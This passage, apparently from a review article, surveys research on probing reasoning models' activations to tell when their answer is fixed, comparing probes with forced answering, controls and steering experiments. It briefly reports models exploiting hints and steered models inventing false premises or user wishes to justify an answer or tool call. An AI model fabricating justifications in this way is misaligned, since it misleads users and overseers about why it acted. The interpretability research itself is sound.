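Running a probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. An attention probe can keep running totals of exp(q · h) and of exp(q · h) × (v · h) for each option, then divide to get the outputs, so it doesn't need to reread the prefix at each token. With four options and 2,560 numbers per activation, this takes about 13,000 multiplications per token, compared with several billion for a forward pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. Forced answering requires extra passes at every cut. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) uses forced answering to look for signs that a model is exploiting a hint, and describes the extra computation as acceptable for audits but too much for live monitoring.

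Most of the work of using a probe comes before running it. Saving every layer's activations for 5,280 traces of 1,000 tokens each would take nearly a terabyte of storage, even for that small model. Researchers also have to train new probes for each model, but they can use forced answering on a model they have never studied.

Forced answering needs no labels, but probes do. A probe that predicts which option a model will choose can take its labels from the finished traces, while a probe that predicts correctness needs an answer key. Datta and colleagues and Scalena and colleagues get their labels from forced answers, so their probes essentially approximate forced answering with less compute. If the suffix elicits a placeholder instead of a settled answer, the probe is trained on that placeholder. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can inherit such biases.

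Forced answering lets the model write any answer to an open-ended question, whereas a probe for the final option needs a fixed list. Xu and colleagues limited their list to 20 tokens and had GPT-4.1 invent wrong options to turn mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions. Probes for stability, stage or correctness don't need a list, but they don't reveal the answer. Datta and colleagues use their probes to decide when to stop the reasoning before a web search, then force the model to write the query. Stopping with the general probe saved 42 per cent of the reasoning tokens, and the query's average cosine similarity to the original was 0.987. Random stopping saved 46 per cent with a similarity of 0.972, so the probe added little on this task.

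A probe also doesn't change the trace. Forced answering inserts an unfamiliar ending, and the model processes several more tokens before it answers, so it could compute something new. This may make forced answers better or worse. Early in DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, when the two methods disagreed, the forced answer matched the final one more often than the probe did. For GPT-OSS on the same benchmark, the probe did better.

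When a probe finds an answer that the model would not give if a suffix forced it to answer, the probe may be detecting a preference that the suffix disrupted, or information that the model isn't using yet. Dalton therefore recommends checking early probe readings against the model's output probabilities and experiments that change the activations.

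## Does a successful probe show that the model has decided?

A probe that predicts the final answer halfway through a trace does not necessarily show that the model has decided. The probe may be detecting the word the model is about to write, working out or guessing the answer from the question, or detecting an answer already written in the trace.

### Three rival explanations

Suppose a model is working out which of five people has a key. Its trace reads "Ben left early, so that leaves", and the next word will be "Anna". The activation at "leaves" has to contain whatever the model needs to write "Anna", so a probe there will probably output Anna, even if the next sentence of the trace rules Anna out. If Anna is also the final answer, the probe's output is scored as a correct prediction of the conclusion, though the probe may only have detected the next word.

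A probe can also work out the answer itself, because the activations encode the question. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves everything in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A probe may need only a simple feature of the question to guess well. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly. If the model fails mainly on questions about events after its training data ends, the probe only has to detect the year in the question. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that the input's format was enough for probes to separate types of reasoning perfectly.

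A probe may also succeed because the text it uses already states the answer. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether a small model's answers to logic questions would be correct, using all the text before the final answer line. In a later audit of 1,557 answers, 56 per cent had stated the correct conclusion before that line. Attention probes are especially prone to this problem because they could pick up an answer stated thousands of tokens earlier.

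Kirin then used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. But on another 1,164 questions, token confidence combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the activations, so much of the signal could have been question difficulty. Difficulty didn't explain all of it, because when the model had given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74 per cent of the time. However, a fine-tuned language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe.

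### One position, two targets

Han and colleagues tested the next-word explanation directly. They used DecisionDepth, a synthetic task in which a model applies rules to find the right candidate among several. Each candidate appears once in the problem, in the same role and at a random position, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning and answered correctly in 98.7 per cent of 1,040 traces.

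They selected the correct traces that name a wrong candidate before the right one, and took the activation at the token just before that wrong candidate. At this point the final answer hasn't appeared in the reasoning, and the next candidate mentioned is a different one. They trained two probes of the same type on these activations, one to predict the next candidate mentioned and one to predict the final answer. Each probe is small, with about 20,000 weights. It compresses the activation and the model's representation of each candidate to four numbers each, then scores how well they match.

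The emission gap compares the two accuracies after subtracting what chance would give. With K candidates,

emission gap = [accuracy on next mention − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − 1/K],

where both fractions are averages over the problems. The chance levels differ because the next mention is always a wrong candidate. With five candidates, a probe that had only learned to avoid the right one would guess the next mention 25 per cent of the time, while a blind guess at the final answer would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

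| Model and task | Positions | Next mention, % (chance) | Final answer, % (chance) | Emission gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6 (23.4) | 22.1 (18.6) | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7 (24.4) | 24.0 (19.2) | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 379 | 70.5 (21.1) | 16.6 (17.3) | 51.1 |

(Each figure is the median of three training runs, so a gap can differ slightly from the one its row implies.)

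The probe could therefore identify a candidate with almost perfect accuracy even when that candidate was not the model's answer. The evidence from Logical Deduction, a public set of ordering puzzles, is weaker. Only 61 traces had a suitable position before the right answer appeared, so Han and colleagues fell back on positions that may come after it.

On DecisionDepth, probes predicted the final answer slightly better than chance, but not by enough to pass the threshold set in advance. With positions after the trace had named the right answer included, there were 883 positions, and accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B passed the threshold at 23.2 per cent, against a chance level of 18.7. The smaller set, without those positions, may therefore also contain a weak signal.

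They also measured the probe's accuracy around the point where the final answer first appears in the conclusion. Sixteen tokens before that point, the probe was right 18.2 per cent of the time, which is chance. Accuracy rose to 39.3 per cent at four tokens before and 85.7 per cent at one token before, then fell to 38.9 per cent two tokens after. That fall is hard to explain if the probe detects a decision, since the model has not changed its answer within two tokens. The model could still encode the decision at another position, which this probe doesn't read.

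A probe might also miss the final answer because it isn't sensitive enough. To check, Han and colleagues added the representation of the right candidate to each activation and retrained the probe. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe recovered the final answer 22.1 per cent of the time with nothing added, 24.9 per cent with the representation added at a thirtieth of full strength, 31.7 per cent at a tenth and 97.5 per cent at full strength. The probe would therefore have detected quite a faint signal of this kind, but the model may encode its answer in some other way. On Logical Deduction the probe missed the signal at a tenth of full strength, so its low score there is weaker evidence that no such signal was present.

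It is also unclear whether the model had made a decision for the probe to find. When Llama-3.1-8B had to answer DecisionDepth problems without reasoning, it was right 17.8 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A model that needs the reasoning trace to reach the answer probably doesn't have the answer yet when it names its first wrong candidate. The experiment shows that a probe can be accurate about a candidate when the model hasn't made a decision, but it doesn't show that models generally decide late.

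### The opposite result on exam questions

On MMLU, Han and colleagues found the reverse. They ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and used the same kind of attention probe as Boppana and colleagues. This time, they defined the next mention as the first option letter in the following 64 tokens. They tested the probes on 467 questions, at every position in the trace where that letter differed from the model's final answer.

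The next-mention probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 23.0 percentage points, and the final-answer probe beat it by 62.8. The final-answer probe's lead was therefore 39.8 points, and it was 40.3 at a second layer. Part of this lead arises because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next mention keeps changing. Adjusting for how much each probe could have gained did not change which one gained more.

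Further checks count against the other rival explanations, although Han and colleagues added them after seeing the main result:

- On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the final-answer probe gave the model's answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct one 11.5 per cent. A probe that solved the questions itself should have been right more often, unless it made the same mistakes as the model.
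- At positions before the trace had referred to any option letter, the final-answer probe still gained 40.2 points. It wasn't copying a letter from the trace, though the trace could have described an option in words.
- Repeating the most recently mentioned letter gained only 17.5 points.

This is much better evidence of an early preference than accuracy alone. But it doesn't show when the model committed to its answer, because the model may later revise a preference that a probe detects early.

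### Why do the two results differ?

The two experiments differ in model, task, positions and type of probe. To separate these factors, Han and colleagues tried to run both tasks on both models with the MMLU procedure. On DecisionDepth, the next-mention probes did not train reliably for either model. With Qwen3.5-4B, training loss fell for only 2 of 12 probes. With Qwen3-8B, one probe at each layer ended with a higher loss than it started with. Han and colleagues therefore reported no accuracies for DecisionDepth, so the comparison is incomplete.

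For Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, the final answer was ahead by 35.6 points at one layer, while a faulty probe made the other layer unreliable. This result is exploratory because the probes had failed an earlier training check. If it holds, the same model produces both orders, so the choice of model can't fully explain which order appears.

Two other differences probably matter. On DecisionDepth, the probe reads the activation immediately before a name, when the model has to encode that name, whereas on MMLU the next letter can be up to 64 tokens away and the model may not have chosen it yet. MMLU also contains many questions that a model can answer from memory, so the model can have a preference from the start. Testing DecisionDepth positions at different distances from the next mention would help separate these effects.

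Han and colleagues also tried to change what the model did by pushing its activations in the direction that made the probe favour another candidate. To check the method, they applied it where the model writes its final answer, which should have changed that answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

They then replaced the whole activation before a mention of one candidate with an activation from before a mention of another. The next mention switched to the other candidate in 70.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent with no replacement. This is consistent with the activation mainly determining the next name, but that would be expected of an activation just before a name. They designed this experiment after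 the first one failed, and did not decide in advance how small a change in the final answer would count as no effect.

### A baseline that reads only the text

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a model's choice between speaking and staying silent. Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation, reasons, and then outputs a symbol for one or the other. Mendi and Bent trained linear probes to predict that choice and compared them with a text-only baseline, a logistic regression on the conversation's word counts that gives more weight to rare words. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.631, so the conversation alone gave some indication of what the model would do.

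Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.664, barely above the baseline. Its score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the trace, then rose to 0.976 at the end. Without the baseline, 0.664 might have looked like a sign that the model had partly decided in advance.

The method can detect a choice at the prompt when the model has made one there. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned another version of the model to choose without reasoning, and a probe on that version reached 0.997 at the prompt, against 0.621 for its text baseline. This makes it less likely that the curve was flat because the probes were applied in the wrong place. The main limitations are the sample of 196 conversations and the small number of positions. The conversations were also three-line reconstructions. On full conversations, the probe did somewhat better than the text baseline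 before any reasoning, so the result doesn't hold for every kind of input.

The jump to 0.976 is harder to interpret than the flat part. By the end of the trace, the model has probably stated its conclusion and is about to output the symbol. The baseline's input includes the conversation but not the trace, so comparing the probe with it can't rule out that the probe is detecting a conclusion stated in the reasoning text.

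A second experiment shows why the position of a probe matters. Mendi and Bent trained probes to identify the reason for speaking, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. In 89 cases the reason in the model's trace differed from the one in the dataset. At the end of the trace, the probe matched the model's stated reason 40.4 per cent of the time and the dataset's reason 20.2 per cent. Before the trace, the figures were 25.8 and 34.8 per cent. The probe at the end may simply have detected the explanation that the model had just written. (The labels are rough, as two people who sorted 120 traces into the same categories agreed on only 38.3 per cent.)

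### What each control excludes

**Shuffled labels** test whether the assumed chance level is right. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Han and colleagues expected a next-mention probe with shuffled labels to score 33.3 per cent, but it scored 42.6. The model tended to discuss the options in order, which made some letters more likely than others. The researchers therefore did not count the experiment as support, even though its main result resembled the one on DecisionDepth.

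Shuffling doesn't rule out that the probe itself has learned to solve the task. Hewitt and Liang measure a probe's capacity to learn by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising them. In their tests on parts of speech, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real labels and 92.8 on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2. The linear probe's score on the real labels is better evidence about the representation, because that probe was much less able to memorise.

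**A text-only baseline** rules out explanations based on the wording, such as question difficulty or an answer already stated, if it reads the same text as the probe. A weak baseline makes the probe look better than it is. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) predicted whether traces would end correctly from eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracks. A flexible classifier using these features reached an AUROC of 0.78 for one model and 0.77 for another, compared with 0.81 for probes on the activations. Logistic regression on the same features did worse. A strong language model used as the baseline may solve the question itself, so Boppana and colleagues let their text monitor reply that the trace has not reached an answer.

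Comparing the probe with a second one, trained to predict the next answer mentioned, rules out the next-word explanation only at positions where that answer differs from the final one. If both probes succeed, the activation contains information about both answers, and the comparison doesn't show which one the model will use.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet. In the larger models, probes at the line break could predict the second line's rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the new second lines used the replacement rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because those models took the rhyme directly from the rhyming word in the first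 line.

When an intervention fails, researchers need to check that it could have worked. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) could predict errors from the first step of a trace with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a text classifier. They conclude that the signal doesn't cause the errors, partly because blending in activations from correct traces didn't improve accuracy. But one such blend reduced a model's accuracy from 65 per cent to zero, so it seems to have broken the model instead of testing whether the signal causes errors.

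A successful intervention also has limits as evidence. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that steering that continues while the model writes its answer may push it directly towards an answer word. Information in the activations can also be usable without being what the model decided. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds on an experiment in which researchers took traces that ended in a wrong answer and copied certain activations from them into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. That run produced the correct answer.

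## Is the answer fixed before the reasoning begins?

A probe applied partway through a trace may pick up an answer that the text already contains. If a probe can predict the final answer before the first token of reasoning, when there is no such text, the information must come from the prompt or from something the model computed while processing it. These predictions are almost perfect on some tasks and no better than chance on others.

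### Probing the last token of the prompt

Cox and colleagues studied five instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each of the four tasks has two possible answers. The model judges whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as someone at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone), whether an action is socially appropriate, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, or whether a statement fits a short ordering puzzle. These models reason step by step when a prompt asks them to, and every prompt here ends with "Let's think step by step:". The probe uses the activation at that final colon.

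The probe is a difference-of-means direction, calculated from 500 training questions per task. A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its activation and that direction. "Yes" and "no" were randomly assigned to options A and B, so the direction can't simply encode a letter.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Probe AUROC across models |
|---|---|---|---|
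| Anachronisms | 78.4 | 79.6 | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Social Chemistry (appropriate actions) | 85.8 | 85.6 | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Sports Understanding | 72.2 | 81.5 | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical Deduction (ordering puzzles) | 68.6 | 78.2 | 0.688 to 0.878 |

(Accuracies are averages over the five models.)

The probes did best on the two tasks where reasoning hardly changed accuracy, and worst on Logical Deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the answers to these ordering puzzles during the trace. But reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes did much better. Within Logical Deduction, the pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. The smaller model was right only 62 per cent of the time on a two-way question, so it may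 often have been close to guessing, and no probe can predict a guess that depends on later sampling.

The near-perfect scores can't come from a probe that only detects the correct answer. The models got about a fifth of the anachronism questions wrong, and the probe predicted their answers almost perfectly all the same, which means it also predicted most of their mistakes. (The exception would be if nearly all those errors were outputs with no readable answer.)

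The logit lens gives some idea of what the probe directions encode. The top tokens include "impossible" for anachronisms, and "inappropriate" and "unacceptable" for social judgements, along with many meaningless fragments. Cox and colleagues therefore think each direction represents a general concept that happens to answer the question, and that the model has no separate feature meaning "my answer is no".

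### Changing the answer by steering

To test whether the models use this direction, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations while the model wrote its response:

h′ = h + αw.

Here w is the probe direction at the probe's best layer, and α sets the steering strength, from −20 to 20. The researchers steered the model only on questions it had answered correctly, and always towards the wrong answer.

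A large enough disturbance of any kind can stop a model from reasoning properly, and a model that guesses on a balanced yes-or-no task will change half its answers. They therefore also steered with random vectors of the same length as w and at right angles to it, drawing a new one for each question. The random vectors changed up to about half of the answers. Steering along the probe direction changed more in every model and task, most clearly in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random vectors affected those two models less.

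When steering produced a wrong answer, GPT-5-mini judged whether the stated premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. In confabulation, the model states a false premise that supports the new answer. One steered model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him plausible. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Another model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that a statement saying so was implausible.

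Cox and colleagues defend their interpretation by arguing that confabulation requires choosing a false premise that fits the steered answer, so the model can still reason. They also argue that non-entailment suggests the answer can change without the written reasoning changing to support it. But in a random sample of 200 of these traces, GPT-5-mini labelled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, while 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Traces with both faults became more common as steering got stronger, as they would if the model's reasoning were generally breaking down. Non-entailment could also result from steering the answer word directly, since the steering continued to the end of the response. The comparison with random vectors is stronger evidence that the steering direction matters.

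### Does this carry over to reasoning models?

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower on the other three tasks. Steering had a negligible effect compared with random vectors, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that a reasoning model works out most of its answer in the trace and depends less on any early preference, but also say their steering method may be too weak for such models.

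A study of two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, gives some support to the second explanation. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) examined the models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. Linear probes predicted these decisions before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. They did not steer GPT-OSS-20B because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and they thought it needed a different technique. The weak effect that Cox and colleagues found in that model may therefore have more to do with its architecture than with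 reasoning models in general.

The steered models often made up support for the new decision. When Qwen3-4B was asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, it normally explained that it couldn't. When steered towards calling a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two language-model judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They judged that the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes in 53 of them.

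The high probe scores call for some caution because the prompt alone may be enough to predict the decision. Some prompts in one of the benchmarks may offer no tools, and a probe could detect that even if the model had not decided anything. Two-way choices are also not always predictable early. Mendi and Bent studied a reasoning model's choice between speaking and staying silent, and their probe was no better than a text-only baseline until late in the trace.

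How often the answer changes during reasoning also depends on how the model was trained. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared each model's forced answer before any reasoning with its final answer on five multiple-choice datasets, mostly of commonsense and analytical questions. The answer changed in 25 per cent of cases for instruction-tuned models, 24 per cent for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and 65 per cent for distilled models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The distilled models also began with much higher entropy. Some of this difference may come from the forced-answer format, since a model trained on long traces has had little practice at answering without one.

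Lewis-Lim and colleagues add that an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was post-hoc, because the model may have considered alternatives and returned to its first choice. In QwQ-32B, one of the reasoning models, the probability of the final answer changed noticeably during traces that left the answer unchanged.

### Computations that have to be written out

On some tasks, the answer isn't available early. Xu and colleagues applied their Tele-Lens to twelve tasks, three of which require an explicit procedure. One is the digit-counting task described earlier. In another, the model receives a list of links that form either one ring or two, and has to say whether two points are on the same ring. In the third, it has to give the last digit of the largest sum obtainable from a subsequence of numbers. Without a reasoning trace, models' accuracy on the first two was close to chance.

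The lens's accuracy was also close to chance until about one step before the reasoning was complete. On the counting task, the probability of the final answer jumped after the last digit for Qwen3-32B, as it had for the smaller model. On the ring task, the probability jumped only once the trace contained a complete path between the points or a full circuit of a ring. On commonsense and exam questions, by contrast, accuracy rose in the first few tokens.

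Xu and colleagues describe these early signals as a coarse "gist" of the answer rather than the result of a plan. Their main evidence is that on almost all tasks, the lens's early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave with its thinking mode off. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lens reads one position and can only approximate what the model could extract from the whole prompt, so the model may have had more than a gist.

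Another result is more direct evidence against detailed planning. When trained to predict the total length of the trace from its first tokens, the lens did well on the counting and subsequence tasks, where a longer input means a longer trace. It was unreliable on most other tasks, including the ring task, where the length depends on the path between the two points.

Even a coarse signal can show which questions need reasoning. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write five tokens of its trace, then made it answer directly if the confidence measured with the lens was already high. With a strict threshold, this skipped the reasoning on 16.2 per cent of commonsense questions, 12.4 per cent of MMLU questions and none of the counting problems. Average accuracy fell by 0.03 points, but it couldn't have fallen far because the rule skipped the reasoning on only 2.8 per cent of questions across all tasks.

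*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that answers to school word problems also form late. When Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters had to answer after each reasoning step, the answer was unavailable at first and emerged gradually. Cox and colleagues used models of the same family and sizes, and their probes predicted those models' judgements about anachronisms almost perfectly before any reasoning. So the choice of model can't be the only reason some answers form early and others late.

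In most of the results, whether the answer is fixed early depends on the task. If the model can recognise or recall the answer, as with an anachronism like an iPhone in 1945 or a fact in an exam question, it usually favours one answer strongly before the trace begins. If the answer depends on a long chain of intermediate results, the trace has to produce them first. This also varies by model, because one model may have to write out a calculation that another can do in a single forward pass.

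### Forecasts and the car wash

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested how much reasoning matters when a model forecasts the news, a task that seems to require weighing evidence carefully. The 32-billion-parameter model they tested had been trained to answer questions such as which court will hold a hearing. Most prompts in the main test set include news articles. The researchers inserted an empty reasoning block to force an immediate answer, and compared it with the most common answer from ten runs with normal reasoning.

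The two matched on 67 per cent of questions in the main set, and on 64 and 56 per cent in two other sets. The questions are open-ended, so few of these matches can be luck. The mismatches are harder to interpret because free answers also vary from run to run. In a smaller model from the same family, the most common answer to a question accounted for 30 to 66 per cent of runs, depending on the sampling temperature, so two separate batches of normal runs would probably disagree on some questions too.

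Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main set. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4 per cent of cases and ended at the same wrong answer in 72 per cent. The correct answer was usually missing from the candidates the model produced when forced to answer. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly sharpens a choice among answers the model already has.

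Sarfati and colleagues also divided the questions into thirds by the entropy of the forced answer. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54 to 56 per cent in the most certain third, from 35 to 39 in the middle third and from 9 to 13 in the least certain. They recommend reasoning for the middle third and looking for more evidence for the least certain, but accuracy rose by four points in both, and each had only about 100 questions. The evidence is stronger for their classifier, which used the forced-answer distribution to decide when to skip reasoning and saved 30 to 47 per cent of tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

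Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a single question. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Reasoning helped very little, although 9 of the 10 correct answers came from runs with thinking switched on. (It had seemed to help much more in a first experiment with a limit of 1,024 tokens, but many of those runs had stopped before reaching an answer, and so didn't count as wrong.)

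Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, Jo asked the oracle whether the model would say "walk" or "drive". The oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 runs (68 per cent), compared with 17 per cent of the time on activations from unrelated prompts. It also answered "walk" for five of the six runs in which the model went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it, but calls the activation evidence preliminary.

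The evidence is weaker than the title implies, because most of it comes from just before the recommendation rather than before the reasoning. At the start of the response, the oracle replied "walk" for only 6 of the 16 runs that ended in that answer. The oracle is also a version of Qwen3-8B, so it may be recovering the topic from the activations and giving its own answer to the car-wash question, which would usually be "walk". The unrelated prompts don't test for this. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the question. With activations that included the recommendation, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked what answer the model would give.

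### Can reasoning overturn an early answer?

A probe can predict an answer before the reasoning begins even if the model would abandon that answer after reading a good argument against it. Cox and colleagues tested whether changing the reasoning would change the answer, using 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one version, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In the other, they had GPT-5 make small changes to the model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

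| Task | Answers changed, reasoning removed (%) | Answers changed, misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2 to 14 | 52 to 78 |
| Social Chemistry | 0 to 2 | 10 to 38 |
| Sports Understanding | 10 to 52 | 16 to 54 |
| Logical Deduction | 0 to 20 | 18 to 40 |

(Ranges are across the five models.)

On anachronism questions, the models seldom needed their reasoning to reach an answer, and a probe could predict the answer almost perfectly without it. Yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but held "defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can overturn them. In ordinary use, an early leaning may last mainly because the model's own reasoning seldom contradicts it.

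On Logical Deduction, the probes did poorly, but removing the reasoning changed few answers, so a weak probe doesn't mean the model has no answer available. The model may have worked out the answer while processing the words that asked for it, which come after the position the probe used. The test was also fairly easy, since it covered only questions the model had got right and the prompt still contained worked examples with reasoning.

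Cox and colleagues replaced all of the reasoning with the misleading version. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) instead altered one step of a correct trace and let the model continue from there, which left it more of the reasoning to write and so more chance to recover. With Gemma 2 9B, the error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school word problems, 22.3 per cent on MMLU and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy fell across the same three sets of tasks, from 86.5 to 74.8 to 57.9 per cent.

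Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the model doesn't use its written reasoning. But the word-problem experiments in *The Last Word Often Wins* suggest that models of about this size usually can't solve such problems without first writing some of the steps. It's more likely that Gemma recalculated the altered step from the question, which was still in its context. The final answer can therefore stay the same despite an error in the trace, even if it wasn't fixed in advance.

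Dalton describes a clear case of the opposite, where the model started with the right answer and lost it during its reasoning. Two training stages of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 solved 99 and 98 of 100 short additions without reasoning. When the earlier stage wrote out its working, it got a wrong sum on 10 problems that both stages could solve outright. When Dalton gave both stages that complete working, the earlier one repeated the wrong sum on all 10 problems and the later one on 7.

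Even mostly correct working temporarily made forced answers less accurate. With two thirds of a trace in place, they were right only 17 to 22 per cent of the time, but accuracy recovered to between 89 and 96 per cent once the working was complete. Dalton suggests that partial results in the text draw the model towards intermediate numbers, even if it still has the information needed for the full sum. A forced answer can therefore be correct at the prompt and then wrong for a long stretch of the reasoning.

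## Where in the trace does the answer stop changing?

In the additions Dalton studied, a model could often give the right sum before it wrote anything, then failed to give it for most of the trace and recovered it near the end. One could say the model had its answer from the start, or settled on one only in the last few lines. Researchers who want to locate the commitment point, the step after which the answer no longer changes, have to choose between such descriptions, and they have made different choices.

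### Six rules applied to one trajectory

Suppose a model solves a counting problem in ten steps of equal length and answers 12. In step 7 it tries a second method, which briefly suggests 15. Forcing an answer before the first step and after each one gives this invented trajectory:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
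| Probability of 12 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The loosest rule picks the first step at which the forced answer matches the final one. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) calls this the "golden step". Datta and colleagues look for the last change in the answer, both in the raw trajectory and after smoothing it with their hold-for-k rule, which accepts a new answer only once it has lasted k steps. Scalena and colleagues pick the step with the largest single rise in confidence, which they call the commitment boundary.

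*Concise-9B* uses the first readout that gives the final answer and after which the answer never changes. This would be the same as the last change if the study forced an answer after every step, but it does so only every 2,048 tokens. Here that might mean readouts after steps 3, 6 and 9. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses yes-or-no questions, applies the strictest rule. The final answer must have a probability of at least 88 per cent and remain the more probable answer from then on.

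| Rule | Formula | Commitment point | Trace remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match | min { i : Aᵢ = Aₙ } | Step 2 | 80 |
| Largest rise | the i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ | Step 4 | 60 |
| Last change after smoothing, k = 2 | the last change in Ã, where Ãᵢ = Aᵢ if Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁, and otherwise Ãᵢ₋₁ | Step 5 | 50 |
| All later readouts agree, one every three steps | min { j : rⱼ, rⱼ₊₁, … all equal the final answer } | Step 6 | 40 |
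| Last change | t* + 1, where t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ } | Step 8 | 20 |
| Confident and no later change | min { i : pᵢ ≥ 0.88 and Aₛ = Aₙ for every s ≥ i } | Step 9 | 10 |

Depending on the rule, the model has written between 20 and 90 per cent of this trace when it commits.

### Is there one decisive step?

Scalena and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 on two sets of competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), the ZebraLogic puzzles and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. To compare traces, they rescaled the confidence at each step to

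(pᵢ − p₀) / (pₙ − p₀),

so that every trace starts at 0 and ends at 1. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500, most steps were close to one of these two values, with few in between. Across 3,119 of the model's traces, the largest rise had a median size of 4.6 times the second largest.

That ratio matters because even a gradual trajectory has a largest rise. If confidence rose by 0.09 at each of nine steps and by 0.10 at the tenth, the tenth step would be the boundary under this rule, although the ratio would be only 1.1. A ratio of 4.6 is good evidence that GPT-OSS-20B's confidence usually jumps. Scalena and colleagues give the ratio only for this model, and describe the other two models' intermediate guesses as noisier.

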